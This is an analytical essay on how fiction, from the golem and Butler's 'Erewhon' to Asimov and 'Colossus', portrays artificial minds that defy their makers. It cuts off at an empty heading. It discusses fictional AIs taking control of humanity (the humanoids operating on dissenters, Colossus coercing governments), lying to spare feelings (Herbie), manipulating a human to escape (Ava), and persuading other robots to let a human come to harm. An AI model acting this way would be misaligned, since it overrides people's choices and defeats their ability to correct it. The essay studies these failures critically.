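# How fiction portrays the unpredictable and potentially harmful behaviour of artificial minds

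## What counts as an artificial mind in fiction, and what makes one unpredictable

An artificial mind in fiction is a being that was made rather than born in the ordinary way, and that perceives, decides and acts. Writers have imagined such beings for almost three thousand years, made of clay, bronze, flesh, clockwork and software. Often the being does something its makers did not expect, and someone is harmed. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* describes the AI Narratives project, whose researchers found that many of these stories are about control: people make a tool they cannot master, or one that acquires purposes of its own and turns against them.

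This definition is wider than the usual one. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, an online reference work, most writers would call a computer or other machine an AI only if it were self-aware. But some of the most important artificial beings in fiction are not machines. Victor Frankenstein assembles his creature from dead bodies. Karel Čapek's robots, the first characters to be called robots, are also made of flesh. The factory in his play has a kneading trough for the paste, vats for livers and brains, and a mill that spins nerves and veins. Endersby (2022), in *Robots in Science Fiction*, calls them living creatures that are in effect machines. Their owners buy them, give them orders and scrap them when they wear out, much as later characters treat computers. Self-awareness is also an awkward test because characters can see what a being does but often cannot establish whether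 it is self-aware.

A clockwork figure that only repeats its motions does not count as an artificial mind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reserves the word "automaton" for such figures, and notes that stories often hint that an automaton can think, in which case it is really a robot. In Homer's *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus makes moving tripods that wait on the other gods, which are closer to automata, and golden handmaidens with intelligence and speech, who are closer to minds.

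"Unpredictable" here describes conduct that the people in the story do not foresee, though the audience may well do so. Those people may reason badly or lack information, or the conduct may be impossible to predict even in principle. Unpredictable conduct is not necessarily harmful. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a killing machine comes to understand human feeling well enough to sacrifice itself for people, which nobody expected.

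### The lineage, from the golem to *Ex Machina*

After the Greek figures, the oldest in the European tradition is the golem of Jewish legend, a clay body brought to life by ritual. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Androids* places the golem, Frankenstein's creature and Čapek's robots in one tradition, and how they are made reflects what people thought possible. Until the nineteenth century, most people believed organic compounds could not be synthesised, so a made creature of flesh had to come from magic or, as in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), from assembly, while a century later Čapek could imagine making such creatures on a production line.

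In between, writers began to portray machines as rivals to humanity. Samuel Butler raised the possibility in a newspaper letter of 1863 and again in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899), a chess-playing automaton apparently murders the man who built it. Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Endersby notes that by the time the play reached London in 1923, it was available in thirty languages.

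Attitudes to robots have shifted back and forth since. *Robots*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, traces these shifts through the American pulp magazines. The robot in Abner Gelula's "Automaton" (1931) has designs on its creator's daughter, and the one in Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934) takes over the world. By the end of the decade, sympathetic robots were more common. Isaac Asimov began his robot stories in 1940 and soon gave his robots the Three Laws of Robotics, which require them, in order of priority, to avoid harming humans or letting them come to harm, to obey humans, and to preserve themselves. He presented the Laws as an answer to the "Frankenstein complex", his name for the fear that a created being will turn on its creator. The encyclopedia finds little evidence of that fear in the robot stories published around the same time as his first ones.

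Suspicion returned with the atom bomb, and most robot stories of the 1950s involve conflict between people and machines. Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) put the mind in a spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, which has no humanlike body. *The Terminator* (1984) revived the killer robot in film.

In films since 2010, it is less clear whether robots threaten people or people threaten robots. According to the encyclopedia, the robots in *The Machine* (2013) and *Ex Machina* (2015) are not necessarily their makers' enemies, and the androids in the television series *Westworld* (2016–2022) want their freedom. Becky Chambers's novels go further, and people are the danger to her character Sidra. *Five Memorably Unique Takes on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes Sidra as an AI living illegally in a synthetic human body, who has to avoid small mistakes that would give her away.

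### Butler's evolving machines

Butler gave an argument as well as a story. He was a young Englishman living in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared in a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. It treats machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays among plants and animals. Butler argues that people are breeding their own successors, and will end up being to machines what horses and dogs now are to people. He calls for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if this is already impossible, human servitude has already begun.

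*Erewhon* is a traveller's account of a country that has banned machinery, and three of its chapters reproduce the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. The treatise argues that conscious life would have seemed impossible to anyone who saw the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust, so the apparent lack of consciousness in a steam engine doesn't guarantee that its descendants will lack it too. A new kind of mind might differ from animal minds as much as animal minds differ from vegetables, and human experience would then be no help in imagining it. The treatise's writer fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine.

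He then takes up the most natural objection, that machines exist to serve and die out when they stop being useful, so they must always remain inferior. In the second chapter, *The Machines*, he replies that machines advance by serving, because each improvement rewards the person who makes it and leaves everyone a little more dependent. By now, he reckons, people stripped of every machine and all mechanical knowledge would be extinct in six weeks. He answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by comparing people to the bumblebees that red clover needs to reproduce. Nobody, he argues, concludes from this need that clover has no reproductive system.

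The concluding chapter of *The Machines* answers the last objection, that an engine has no will of its own, by arguing that a person is no freer. A person does what constitution and circumstances dictate, "as certainly and regularly as though he were a machine", and observers talk of chance, free choice or spontaneity only because they know too little about these causes. The engine driver can stop the train whenever he pleases, but he pleases to do so only at certain places, and he works for food and warmth much as the engine works for coal and water.

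This is a weak argument for destroying machinery. Consciousness once arose from unpromising matter, so it could happen again, but that is no reason to expect it from steam engines. Depending on machines also doesn't make people subject to them, just as people would die without wheat but are not ruled by it. A rival Erewhonian philosopher argues that machines are extra limbs, with a spade serving as a longer forearm, and that man is a "machinate mammal". He loses the debate, and the country destroys every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff chosen after a long argument over whether to spare a washerwoman's mangle.

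Butler did not fully endorse the treatise either. In his prefaces to *Erewhon*, he denied that he was laughing at Darwin and hinted that the chapters were an example of the "specious misuse of analogy" aimed at another book, which he declined to name. Even so, later fiction has often used the treatise's idea that many separate purchases of machines can together produce a future that none of the owners chose. Each machine in the treatise does what its owner bought it to do, and none disobeys or wishes anyone ill.

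### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

A common-sense reply to all such stories is that a machine does what people instruct it to do, so it cannot surprise them. People who make this reply usually cite Ada Lovelace. In 1842 Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published an account of Charles Babbage's lectures on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Babbage designed but never completed. Lovelace's English translation of the account, published in 1843, included long Notes of her own.

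Lovelace wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas about the machine. In Note G of Menabrea and Lovelace, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People often repeat this as the claim that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to perform, but Lovelace did not write "only".

She also thought that someone could give the engine orders without knowing the result. In Note F she pointed out that it could solve a formula nobody had worked out, provided someone knew the series of operations. Her example was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had published competing values for about 295 of the numbers that describe it. They agreed exactly on only 101 and disagreed about whether 14 were positive or negative. She thought the engine would remove the errors of calculation. People could even invent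 arbitrary laws and use the engine to get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement.

A century later, the mathematician Alan Turing took up her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considers a version of the objection which holds that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replies, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." This happens, he says, because he has not calculated enough to know what to expect, or has calculated in a hurry. He argues that the objection rests on the false assumption that as soon as a mind grasps a fact, it also grasps all the fact's consequences.

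Besides carelessness, Turing describes two ways a machine that follows its instructions can still surprise people. He had put a small program on the computer at Manchester which, given one sixteen-figure number, replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not yet tried. However carefully the observer calculates, he lacks the program. Turing also proposed building machines that learn, and expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

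Turing's reply does not show that machines originate anything, so it leaves Lovelace's point largely unanswered. He expected a critic to object that his surprise came from a creative act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that being surprised takes the same creative act whether the cause is a machine, a book or another person, which seems right. Fiction can leave the question of origination open, because a plot can start once the makers know what they asked for but not what will result. Turing's bibliography lists the machine chapters of *Erewhon*, and he and Butler's imaginary writer agree that a machine can follow fixed laws and still be unpredictable because of what the observer does not know.

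### Five causes of surprise

Stories are usually more specific than Turing about what the makers missed. Five causes come up again and again:

- The mind obeys an order too exactly, following the words and defeating the purpose, as when the robots of Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), whose orders are to guard people from harm, resort to lobotomy to keep them happy.
- The mind has to follow rules that conflict, like the mind-reading robot in Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), which must answer questions and must not hurt anyone, when the true answers hurt.
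- The mind has a will of its own: it understands what people want from it and wants something else, as the robot Radius does in *R.U.R.* when he refuses to take orders and asks to be master over people.
- Experience forms the mind's character after its maker has finished, as rejection, beginning with Victor Frankenstein's own, forms that of his creature.
- The mind thinks in ways that people cannot read, so that the young programmer in *Ex Machina* cannot tell whether the android Ava cares for him or is using him to escape.

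Each cause suggests a different mistake. Williamson's inventor might have avoided disaster by wording his orders better. Better wording would not have made Radius obey, because he already understands his orders perfectly well. Much of Frankenstein's mistake comes after the creature is alive. Unreadable thinking is a little different from the other four causes because it is a limit on what observers can understand, and it can hide any of the others.

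All five causes operate in minds that are in working order, which distinguishes them from simple breakdown. Turing separates "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave in ways its designers did not intend, from "errors of conclusion", in which a properly working machine produces something false. The murderous robot in John Sladek's *Tik-Tok* (1983) is at least outwardly a case of breakdown, because its "asimov circuits" have failed and someone could in principle replace them.

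Inborn malice is a different cause of harm. The encyclopedia notes that lifelike automata in early fiction usually turned out to be either hoaxes or the work of the devil. A devilish automaton does harm because of its nature, so different orders or a different upbringing would not have helped. The machine in *The Terminator* is a similar, modern case. It kills because its makers built it to kill, so its behaviour surprises its victims but not its makers.

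One work may combine several causes of unpredictability. HAL has conflicting instructions, and the crew cannot tell from its level, courteous voice what it intends. Characters can also disagree about the cause. In *R.U.R.*, some robots occasionally stop work and grind their teeth. The managers call this Robot's Cramp, attribute it to a defect and send the robots to the stamping mill. By the time Radius refuses an order, the head of the experimental department no longer believes the cause is a fault.

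## Orders obeyed too exactly

Stories about literal obedience, in which a servant follows the words of an order but defeats its purpose, usually follow the same pattern. Someone states only part of what they want, because a human servant would take the rest for granted. A person sent for water, for example, knows to stop when the barrel is full. The artificial servant does what the words require, with more strength or persistence than the speaker imagined, and is hard to stop by the time the speaker notices the mistake. This can happen without malice on anyone's part and without the servant having any wishes of its own.

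### The golem and the broom

People often cite the golem as the oldest example. In a well-known version of the legend, the wife of Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague sends the golem to fetch water for Passover. Nobody tells it to stop, so it keeps pouring until the water runs through the house. This tale appears in a book that Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published in 1909, three centuries after Loew died, and passed off as a manuscript by Loew's son-in-law.

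Golems in older stories cause other problems, or none. In the Babylonian Talmud, which took shape by about the sixth century, a sage named Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. A Polish legend about Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, who died in 1583, reached print in the seventeenth century. In the version Jacob Grimm published in 1808, which names no rabbi, the golem does housework and grows taller every day, until its maker can no longer reach its forehead to rub out the letter that keeps it alive. He orders it to pull off his boots and rubs out the letter as it bends down. The golem obeys as he intended, but he fails to foresee the weight of the clay, which falls on him and kills him.

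Loew entered the golem legend in print only in the 1830s, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) as if Loew himself had claimed to breathe life into the clay. In a common nineteenth-century version, Loew's golem runs wild because he forgets to deactivate it before the Sabbath, which is a failure of maintenance.

The water-carrying golem is therefore about a century younger than Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), and may have been partly inspired by it. Goethe reworked a tale by Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second century, in which the servant is a pestle. Goethe's apprentice, left alone in the house, uses his master's spell to make a broom carry water. When the tub is full, he has forgotten the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves get up and go on carrying water. The master comes home and ends the flood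 with a few words.

The apprentice makes two mistakes. He gives an order with no stopping point, and he has no way to add one later. If he had made only the first mistake, the result would have been no worse than a wet floor. But the master uses the same spell safely, so a reader could conclude that servants who take orders literally are dangerous only to beginners.

### Melville's bell-striker

Herman Melville's *The Bell-Tower* (1855) contradicts that conclusion, because its victim is the greatest engineer of his day. Bannadonna builds a huge bell tower for an Italian republic and secretly makes a metal figure to ring the bell. Every hour, the figure is to leave its sentry box, slide along an oiled groove and bring its manacled arms down on the bell. Twelve girls holding hands decorate the bell, and each stroke has to fall where two of the hands meet. Bannadonna winds the figure up so that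 it will first emerge at one o'clock. He then becomes absorbed in retouching one girl's face, with his back to the groove. The figure comes out on time, aims at the hand it is supposed to strike, and hits Bannadonna's head, which is in the way.

In Melville's "The Bell-Tower", Bannadonna builds a mechanical figure to strike a bell at an exact time and place, with no provision for anyone standing there. It kills Bannadonna, who had set the time himself and so was the person least likely to think he needed a warning. Melville presents this explanation as a conjecture by the more scientific townspeople. Most of the others suspect something supernatural. The two magistrates who found the body never say what they saw, and they have the figure sunk at sea.

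The figure may well have no mind. Bannadonna wanted it to have "the appearance, at least, of intelligence and will", and the magistrates thought they saw it shift under its cloak before he died, but clockwork is enough to explain the blow. If it is only clockwork, it falls outside the definition of an artificial mind, and a machine can kill through literal obedience without having a mind. According to the same townspeople, it was a trial piece for Talus, an iron slave that would be stronger than the lion and more cunning than the ape, yet as patient as an ass.

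Melville's narrator concludes, "So the blind slave obeyed its blinder lord; but, in obedience, slew him." He also gives other explanations, including pride. The great bell later falls because of a flaw from its casting, when Bannadonna struck a frightened workman dead and a splinter fell into the molten metal. The republic overlooked the killing. So the story is also about a man who was already treating people as tools before he built his roughly human-shaped machine, and a better-worded order would have solved only part of the problem.

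### "With Folded Hands"

Unlike the brooms and bell-strikers, which know nothing about people, the machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) understand them very well, which makes the story a harder case.

Its main character, Underhill, sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. They are big, clumsy machines that "could never learn to cope with human unpredictability". His own android clears away an uneaten dinner, and he has to repeat "stop" slowly, at the right pitch, before he can tell it to set the table again. Like the golem, the android obeys literally, but it is only a nuisance. Then a new shop opens, selling small, graceful machines called humanoids. The sign in the window gives the order they all follow, which they call the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

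The humanoids start with business. One visits Underhill's office and asks him to sign over his property in exchange for its service. He answers that he prefers to run his own business, support his family and take care of himself. The humanoid replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, because people no longer need to care for themselves. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more, and the bank will not lend Underhill more money. Driving home upset, Underhill runs a stop light, and a humanoid helping the police explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings. Every car will soon have a humanoid driver, it says, and there will be no need for police "as soon as every human being is completely supervised".

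The reason for each of these steps is hard to dispute on its own. People die in car accidents. Tools cut fingers, so the humanoids take the tools away as well, and they rebuild Underhill's house to make it safer. But almost everything people enjoy carries some risk, and the directive doesn't specify how much risk a person may accept for the sake of something else. There is always a little more harm to prevent, so the humanoids can never protect people enough to satisfy the directive.

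The humanoids also count unhappiness as a harm, so when people with nothing left to do become miserable, they treat the misery with brain surgery. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, a review that compares the directive with Asimov's Three Laws, notes that the operation removes even the memory of having rebelled. This is the most disturbing part of the story, because a complaint would normally show a servant that it had misunderstood, but the humanoids treat it as a symptom, and the patient is grateful afterwards. In John Sladek's story "The Happy Breed" (1967), machines that look after everyone's health similarly conclude that high intelligence causes depression, and put drugs in the food to make people duller.

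Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to be the inventor of the humanoids. In *The Role of Science Fiction in Human-Robot Interaction*, Nihan İşler (2018) traces how he lost control of them. Sledge's government had turned his scientific discoveries into weapons that harmed whole planets. To make amends, he designed machines that would be "forever free from any possible choice of evil". He connected every humanoid to a central brain on the planet Wing IV and made it tamper-proof, even against himself. İşler attributes this decision to Sledge's distrust of human beings.

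By his own reasoning, Sledge was right to make the directive unchangeable. If he could change it, a general who captured him could force him to do so and use the humanoids as a weapon. But the same safeguard also prevents good changes. Sledge learns this when a stranger reaches his island to kill him and set people free. The humanoids seize the stranger and operate on him, and the man thanks them. Sledge then visits the man's planet and finds "Bitter futility, imprisoned in empty splendor."

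The inventor spends almost fifty years running from his own machines. In the flat above Underhill's garage, he finishes a device to use against the central brain, but it fails. The humanoids operate on him, and he wakes up believing that a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their inventor, so the person who knew best what the order was for no longer remembers giving it. Underhill, who enjoyed mending things, ends the story with his hands folded, assuring his humanoid driver that he is perfectly happy so that it will not operate on him too.

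Williamson wrote the story just after the Second World War. In an interview that İşler quotes, he said it came from a general feeling that technology developed with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run. But he also said in the same interview that people had lost too much of their old optimism about technology, and that a utopia without technology was "simply wrongheaded" (McCaffery, 1991, *An Interview with Jack Williamson*). The story's warning is more specific than one against machines in general, since Underhill's old androids were machines too and left him free.

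### Colossus and the enforced peace

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) applies the same logic to nuclear war. The government of a future North America gives a computer, Colossus, complete control of its missiles to deter surprise attacks and keep a frightened president from starting a war by mistake. The computer's designers, led by Charles Forbin, seal it against any attack or interference. Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet machine, Guardian, and demands a link with it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines use their missiles to force the governments to restore it. The machines then act together and take command of the human race.

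Colossus does keep the peace. Governments start wars, so a machine ordered to prevent war has a reason to control governments, and its missiles give it the means. Like Sledge, the designers made their machine impossible to interrupt because they did not trust people. Their plan also required this, since a deterrent would not work if an enemy could switch it off.

The humanoids are polite, offer free trials and never threaten anyone, while Colossus kills to enforce its demands. Forbin knows that he has lost and can go on hating the machine, but the people in Williamson's story may lose the ability to object at all. *Colossus* is also a less clear example of literal obedience, because the machine learns quickly, develops plans well beyond its original task and shows something like pride. A reader could equally see it as a servant with a will of its own.

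### Wiener's warning

Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used the old tales to make an argument about real automation. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) first rejects the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He cites programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice and instruction, could beat the people who had programmed them. He accepts that people may be able to understand any machine they build, given time. But the machine may finish its task long before they understand it, and their criticism would then be too late to be useful.

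He gives the example of an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a stock of bottles nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. His more alarming example is a machine that learns from war games when to launch nuclear weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules and still destroy the country.

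Wiener then compares these machines with magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a couple gets three wishes from a dried paw that a soldier brought back from India. The husband wishes for £200. A man from the factory where their son works tells them that machinery has killed their son, and that the company, while admitting no responsibility, will pay them £200. They wish their son back, hear something knocking at the door in the dark, and use the last wish to send it away. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener draws the moral that magic grants what people ask for, regardless of what they intend or should have asked for, which here included their son's survival.

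The tales are weaker evidence about literal-minded servants than Wiener suggests. The story of the fisherman and the jinni, which he takes from the *Arabian Nights*, is about malice and vanity, since the jinni has sworn to kill whoever frees him and the fisherman escapes by flattering him back into the jar. The monkey's paw is also a doubtful example. A holy man enchanted it to teach people not to defy fate, and it seems to have sought out the son, when a servant that cared only about the £200 would have had many easier ways to get it than through a death. The bottle factory supports the argument better because it involves no ill will.

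Wiener's warning, which does not depend on the tales, applies to any machine that works too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in once the machine has started. He argues that before starting such a machine, people must make sure that its goal is the one they actually want. A badly worded order to a slow servant does little damage, because the speaker can correct it. Wiener explains in the book that people normally get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if necessary. He would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree.

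Being able to stop a machine is not enough if its operator doesn't know when to stop it. Wiener compares this problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient falls over. The factory owner could stop the machines at any time but doesn't know that he should. Goethe's apprentice can see the water rising but has forgotten the word that would stop it. Underhill also soon sees what is happening, but he has no such word to use. Wiener also doubts failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, because engineers can design them only for dangers they have already recognised.

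His remedy is to state the purpose fully, which is harder than it sounds. He warns that a war machine will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmers include survival in the definition of victory. Forbin and his colleagues could claim to have done roughly that, because they built Colossus to ensure the nation's survival, but they did not specify that the nation should also govern itself.

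### Wouldn't a clever servant know what was meant?

An obvious objection to all these stories is that understanding an order already requires guessing much of what the speaker wants. "Fetch water" doesn't mention a bucket, a well or a barrel. A golem that can infer all three from two words should also be able to infer that a full barrel is enough. On this view, a servant clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough not to take orders literally.

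The objection is convincing against the water-carrying golem, which has to be bright when it looks for the river and stupid when it gets back. It also limits what Wiener's comparison can prove. He thought the brain's chief advantage over the computers of his day was its ability to handle vague ideas, so some of the literal-mindedness he feared was a defect of those computers that better ones might not share. Some misunderstandings would remain. Lee McCauley, a computer scientist whom İşler cites, doubts that a robot would understand a command exactly as the person giving it does, since even two people often don't understand each other that exactly. But people manage by asking each other what they meant, and a clever robot could do the same.

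This objection does not settle the matter, because a machine can understand a purpose without adopting it. The humanoid in Underhill's office knows that he wants to keep his business, but it has no instruction to let him. Similarly, a tax lawyer looking for a loophole may understand what the legislators wanted better than most honest taxpayers do. Wiener makes the same point when he writes that a goal-seeking mechanism "will not necessarily seek our goals" unless people design it to. More intelligence would make the humanoids better at predicting what Underhill will object to, and so better at stopping him from acting on it.

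Wiener made a related argument that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. Masters want slaves who are intelligent enough to be useful and who also do as they are told, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagines a clever Greek slave quietly managing a duller Roman master. This is plausible for a human slave, who has his own interests to pursue. The humanoids have none, as far as the reader can tell, yet they also manage their masters, in complete obedience to a one-sentence directive that Underhill did not write.

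A fair objection is that Sledge should have ordered the humanoids to do whatever people really wanted. If he could build a mind that understands intentions, perhaps he could have built one that cares about them. The story shows that a servant may understand what people want and still not act on it, but not that this must happen. The new order would have raised the question of whose wishes count when people disagree, as they had in the war between planets that Sledge lived through.

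It might not have saved him either, because the directive was close to what he wanted when he wrote it. He admits to Underhill that he had been impatient with human ignorance and error and had believed "that science alone could make the perfect world". A humanoid that could read his mind perfectly that day would have found that he wanted to protect people from themselves. He changed his mind only after he saw the result, when he had already made sure that changing it would have no effect.

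## Rules that conflict: Asimov's robots and HAL 9000

Sledge put everything he wanted from the humanoids into one sentence. Five years before Williamson's story appeared, Asimov had divided much the same wishes among the Three Laws of Robotics, which rank human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. The First Law also forbids a robot to let someone come to harm by doing nothing. Things still go wrong in Asimov's stories, usually while the robots are following the Laws, even though the ranking should settle what a robot does when, for example, someone orders it into danger.

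### An answer to the Frankenstein complex

Asimov worked out the Laws in 1940 with John W. Campbell, the editor of Astounding Science Fiction. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a two-part article for computing professionals, quotes Asimov's explanation that he was tired of a stock 1920s plot in which a robot destroyed its creator. He accepted that knowledge has dangers but saw no reason to retreat from it. His own robots would be machines designed by engineers, "not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Engineers add safeguards to machines they know could hurt someone, and the Laws are the robots' safeguard. They are part of the structure of a robot's "positronic" brain, so a robot can't decide to break them the way a person can decide to break the law.

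In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a mathematician uses the phrase "Frankenstein complex" to tease a colleague who fears a robot, then admits that her fear has some justification, which is why the First Law exists. The public in these stories also fears robots. A general in the same story says the government's only defence against opponents of robots has been the promise of an unbreakable First Law.

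Asimov needed robots that obeyed the Laws and still surprised people, because a safeguard that always worked would have left him very little to write about. He later recalled his relief that the wording had "just enough ambiguity" to go on supplying plots. Many of the stories are therefore like detective stories. A robot behaves strangely, and the experts have to work out which Law, in which circumstances, would make it do that. Nobody predicts the behaviour, but it makes sense once the experts find the fact they had overlooked.

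### Speedy's circle

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) was the first story to set out the three Laws in full. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have just arrived at an abandoned mining station on the sunlit side of Mercury. The photocell banks that protect them from the sun are failing, and they need a kilogram of selenium to repair them. Donovan tells their robot, Speedy, to get it from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back. Its radio signal shows that it has circled the pool four times in two hours. When the men ride out on two antique robots to fetch Speedy, it staggers about, recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs away.

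Powell explains that each Law acts in a robot's brain as a "potential", a push whose strength can vary. Donovan's order comes under the Second Law, which normally pushes harder than the Third Law, which protects Speedy, so Speedy should have walked into the danger. But Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so the manufacturer strengthened its Third Law, and Donovan gave his order casually because he thought the errand was routine. Near the pool, carbon monoxide seeping from the ground can corrode a robot's iron body. The danger increases as Speedy gets closer, until the push away from the pool exactly cancels the pull towards it.

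A calculation with our own numbers, not Asimov's, shows why Speedy gets stuck. Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 100 divided by the square of its distance from the pool. At distance 10 the push is only 1, so the robot advances. At distance 4 it is 6.25, so the robot retreats. At distance 5 the push is 4, equal to the pull, and the robot stalls. The balance depends only on distance, so it holds all the way round the pool, which is why Speedy runs in a circle. A firmer order, with a strength of 25, would bring the robot in to distance 2, where the push is also 25, but it still wouldn't reach the selenium.

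The men cannot strengthen the order now, because Speedy is too confused to take a new one, so Donovan suggests increasing the danger instead. Oxalic acid gives off carbon monoxide when it is hot, so they have the antique robots throw two jars of it behind Speedy. In the calculation, making the danger four times as strong would move the balance from distance 5 to distance 10. Speedy does retreat towards the men, but returns when the gas drifts away. Powell realises that changing the strength of the order or the danger only moves the circle.

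Powell decides to use the First Law, which overrides the other two. He walks so far into the sunlight that he cannot get back alive without help, and calls to Speedy. The antique robot he rode out on, which is not supposed to move without a rider, responds first, ignoring his order to stay away. Then Speedy recovers and carries him into the shade. Afterwards the men send Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in 42 minutes.

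The manufacturer had a good reason to protect an expensive robot, and Donovan had no reason to sound urgent. The advance notices for the new model mentioned the stronger Third Law, but the engineers had not thought through how it would combine with an offhand order. Turing described this kind of surprise, in which people know the facts but have not worked out the consequences. Ranking rules settles conflicts only if the higher rule is stronger in every situation, and Speedy's designers strengthened the Third Law without checking whether that was still true. Designers cannot rely on Powell's solution, because it requires someone to nearly die.

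Roger Clarke compares Speedy to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay in a philosophical puzzle. He suggests that a robot should recognise a deadlock and then choose arbitrarily. Some robots in Asimov's later novels do this, picking one option "in a completely unpredictable way" and sticking to it. This prevents the deadlock but deliberately makes the robot unpredictable.

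### What counts as harm

*I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) collects his early robot stories, including two in which the First Law causes trouble largely on its own. In "Liar!" (1941), a robot of an otherwise ordinary model comes off the assembly line able to read minds, and nobody knows why. The staff begin to ask the robot, Herbie, about things that matter to them. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is secretly in love with a younger colleague, and Herbie falsely tells her that the colleague loves her. He also falsely tells Peter Bogert, a mathematician who wants to be director, that the director has resigned and Bogert will succeed him. Calvin discovers the truth when the colleague mentions that he is getting married, and Bogert when he boasts to the director about his promotion.

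Calvin works out that Herbie has been obeying the First Law, which forbids harm without specifying what kind. An ordinary robot knows nothing of disappointment or wounded pride, so it never has to consider whether they count as harm. Herbie can see these feelings, and tells each person whatever will not hurt them. The company had not changed the Law, but Herbie's new ability extended it to kinds of harm that the people who wrote it had not considered. Herbie also seems to count only the immediate pain an answer causes. The lies eventually hurt Calvin more than the truth would have, and even then Herbie tries to comfort her by insisting that the marriage is a dream.

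Calvin takes revenge by confronting Herbie with a dilemma. Herbie knows what went wrong in its own assembly, and the director and Bogert want to know too, but learning it from a machine would humiliate them. Herbie will hurt them whether it answers or stays silent, and the First Law forbids harm through inaction as well as through action. Calvin repeats the dilemma until Herbie collapses, permanently insane. She does this deliberately and says that Herbie deserved it, and the Laws do nothing to protect a robot from an angry owner.

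Herbie could have kept quiet if the First Law had banned only harmful actions. "Little Lost Robot" concerns robots with that narrower law. At a research base among the asteroids, physicists sometimes work in gamma radiation that is harmless to them for short periods. Their robots can't accept the risk that someone will stay too long, so they keep rushing in to rescue people, and the radiation destroys the robots' brains. The government secretly orders a few robots, called Nestors, whose First Law forbids them to harm a person but not to let one come to harm.

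Calvin sees how such a robot could murder a man without breaking the shortened Law. It could let go of a heavy weight above him, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight in time. The Law would permit this because the robot would not expect to hurt him. Once the weight was falling, the robot could change its mind about catching it, and the Law would permit that too, because gravity would be the cause of any injury.

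The trouble begins when a physicist, Gerald Black, loses his temper with a Nestor, swears at it and tells it to go lose itself. Like the golem and the broom, the robot obeys literally, and it hides on a cargo ship among 62 identical-looking normal robots. Whereas Donovan gave his order too weakly in "Runaround", Black spoke so forcefully, and has so much authority over the robot, that nobody else can cancel the command.

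Calvin has to identify the lying Nestor among 63 robots. She drops a weight towards a man and has it knocked aside at the last moment. All 63 robots jump up to save him, with the Nestor copying the rest. She then tells them that deadly electric cables lie in the way, and none moves, because the Nestor has persuaded the others that a robot that dies in a hopeless rescue attempt saves nobody. Finally she takes the man's place and warns the robots of gamma rays, but uses harmless infrared. Only the Nestor has learned enough physics at the base to tell the difference. It gets up to save her, remembering too late that the others will stay seated.

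The second test is more worrying than Calvin's trick with the weight. The 62 normal robots had the complete First Law, but a plausible argument still made them sit and watch a man in what they thought was mortal danger. How a robot acts under the Law depends on its beliefs, which other robots can influence.

Calvin's view of robots is also at odds with Asimov's. She argues that they are superior to people, resent taking orders from inferiors, and obey only because of the First Law. A well-engineered tool would not feel resentment that a law had to restrain. When she catches the Nestor, it mutters about its intelligence and human weakness, and knocks her down before Black stops it with a burst of gamma rays. She believes that what remained of the First Law was still holding it back. The story therefore gives some support to the fear that one of its characters calls the Frankenstein complex.

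### Protecting humanity

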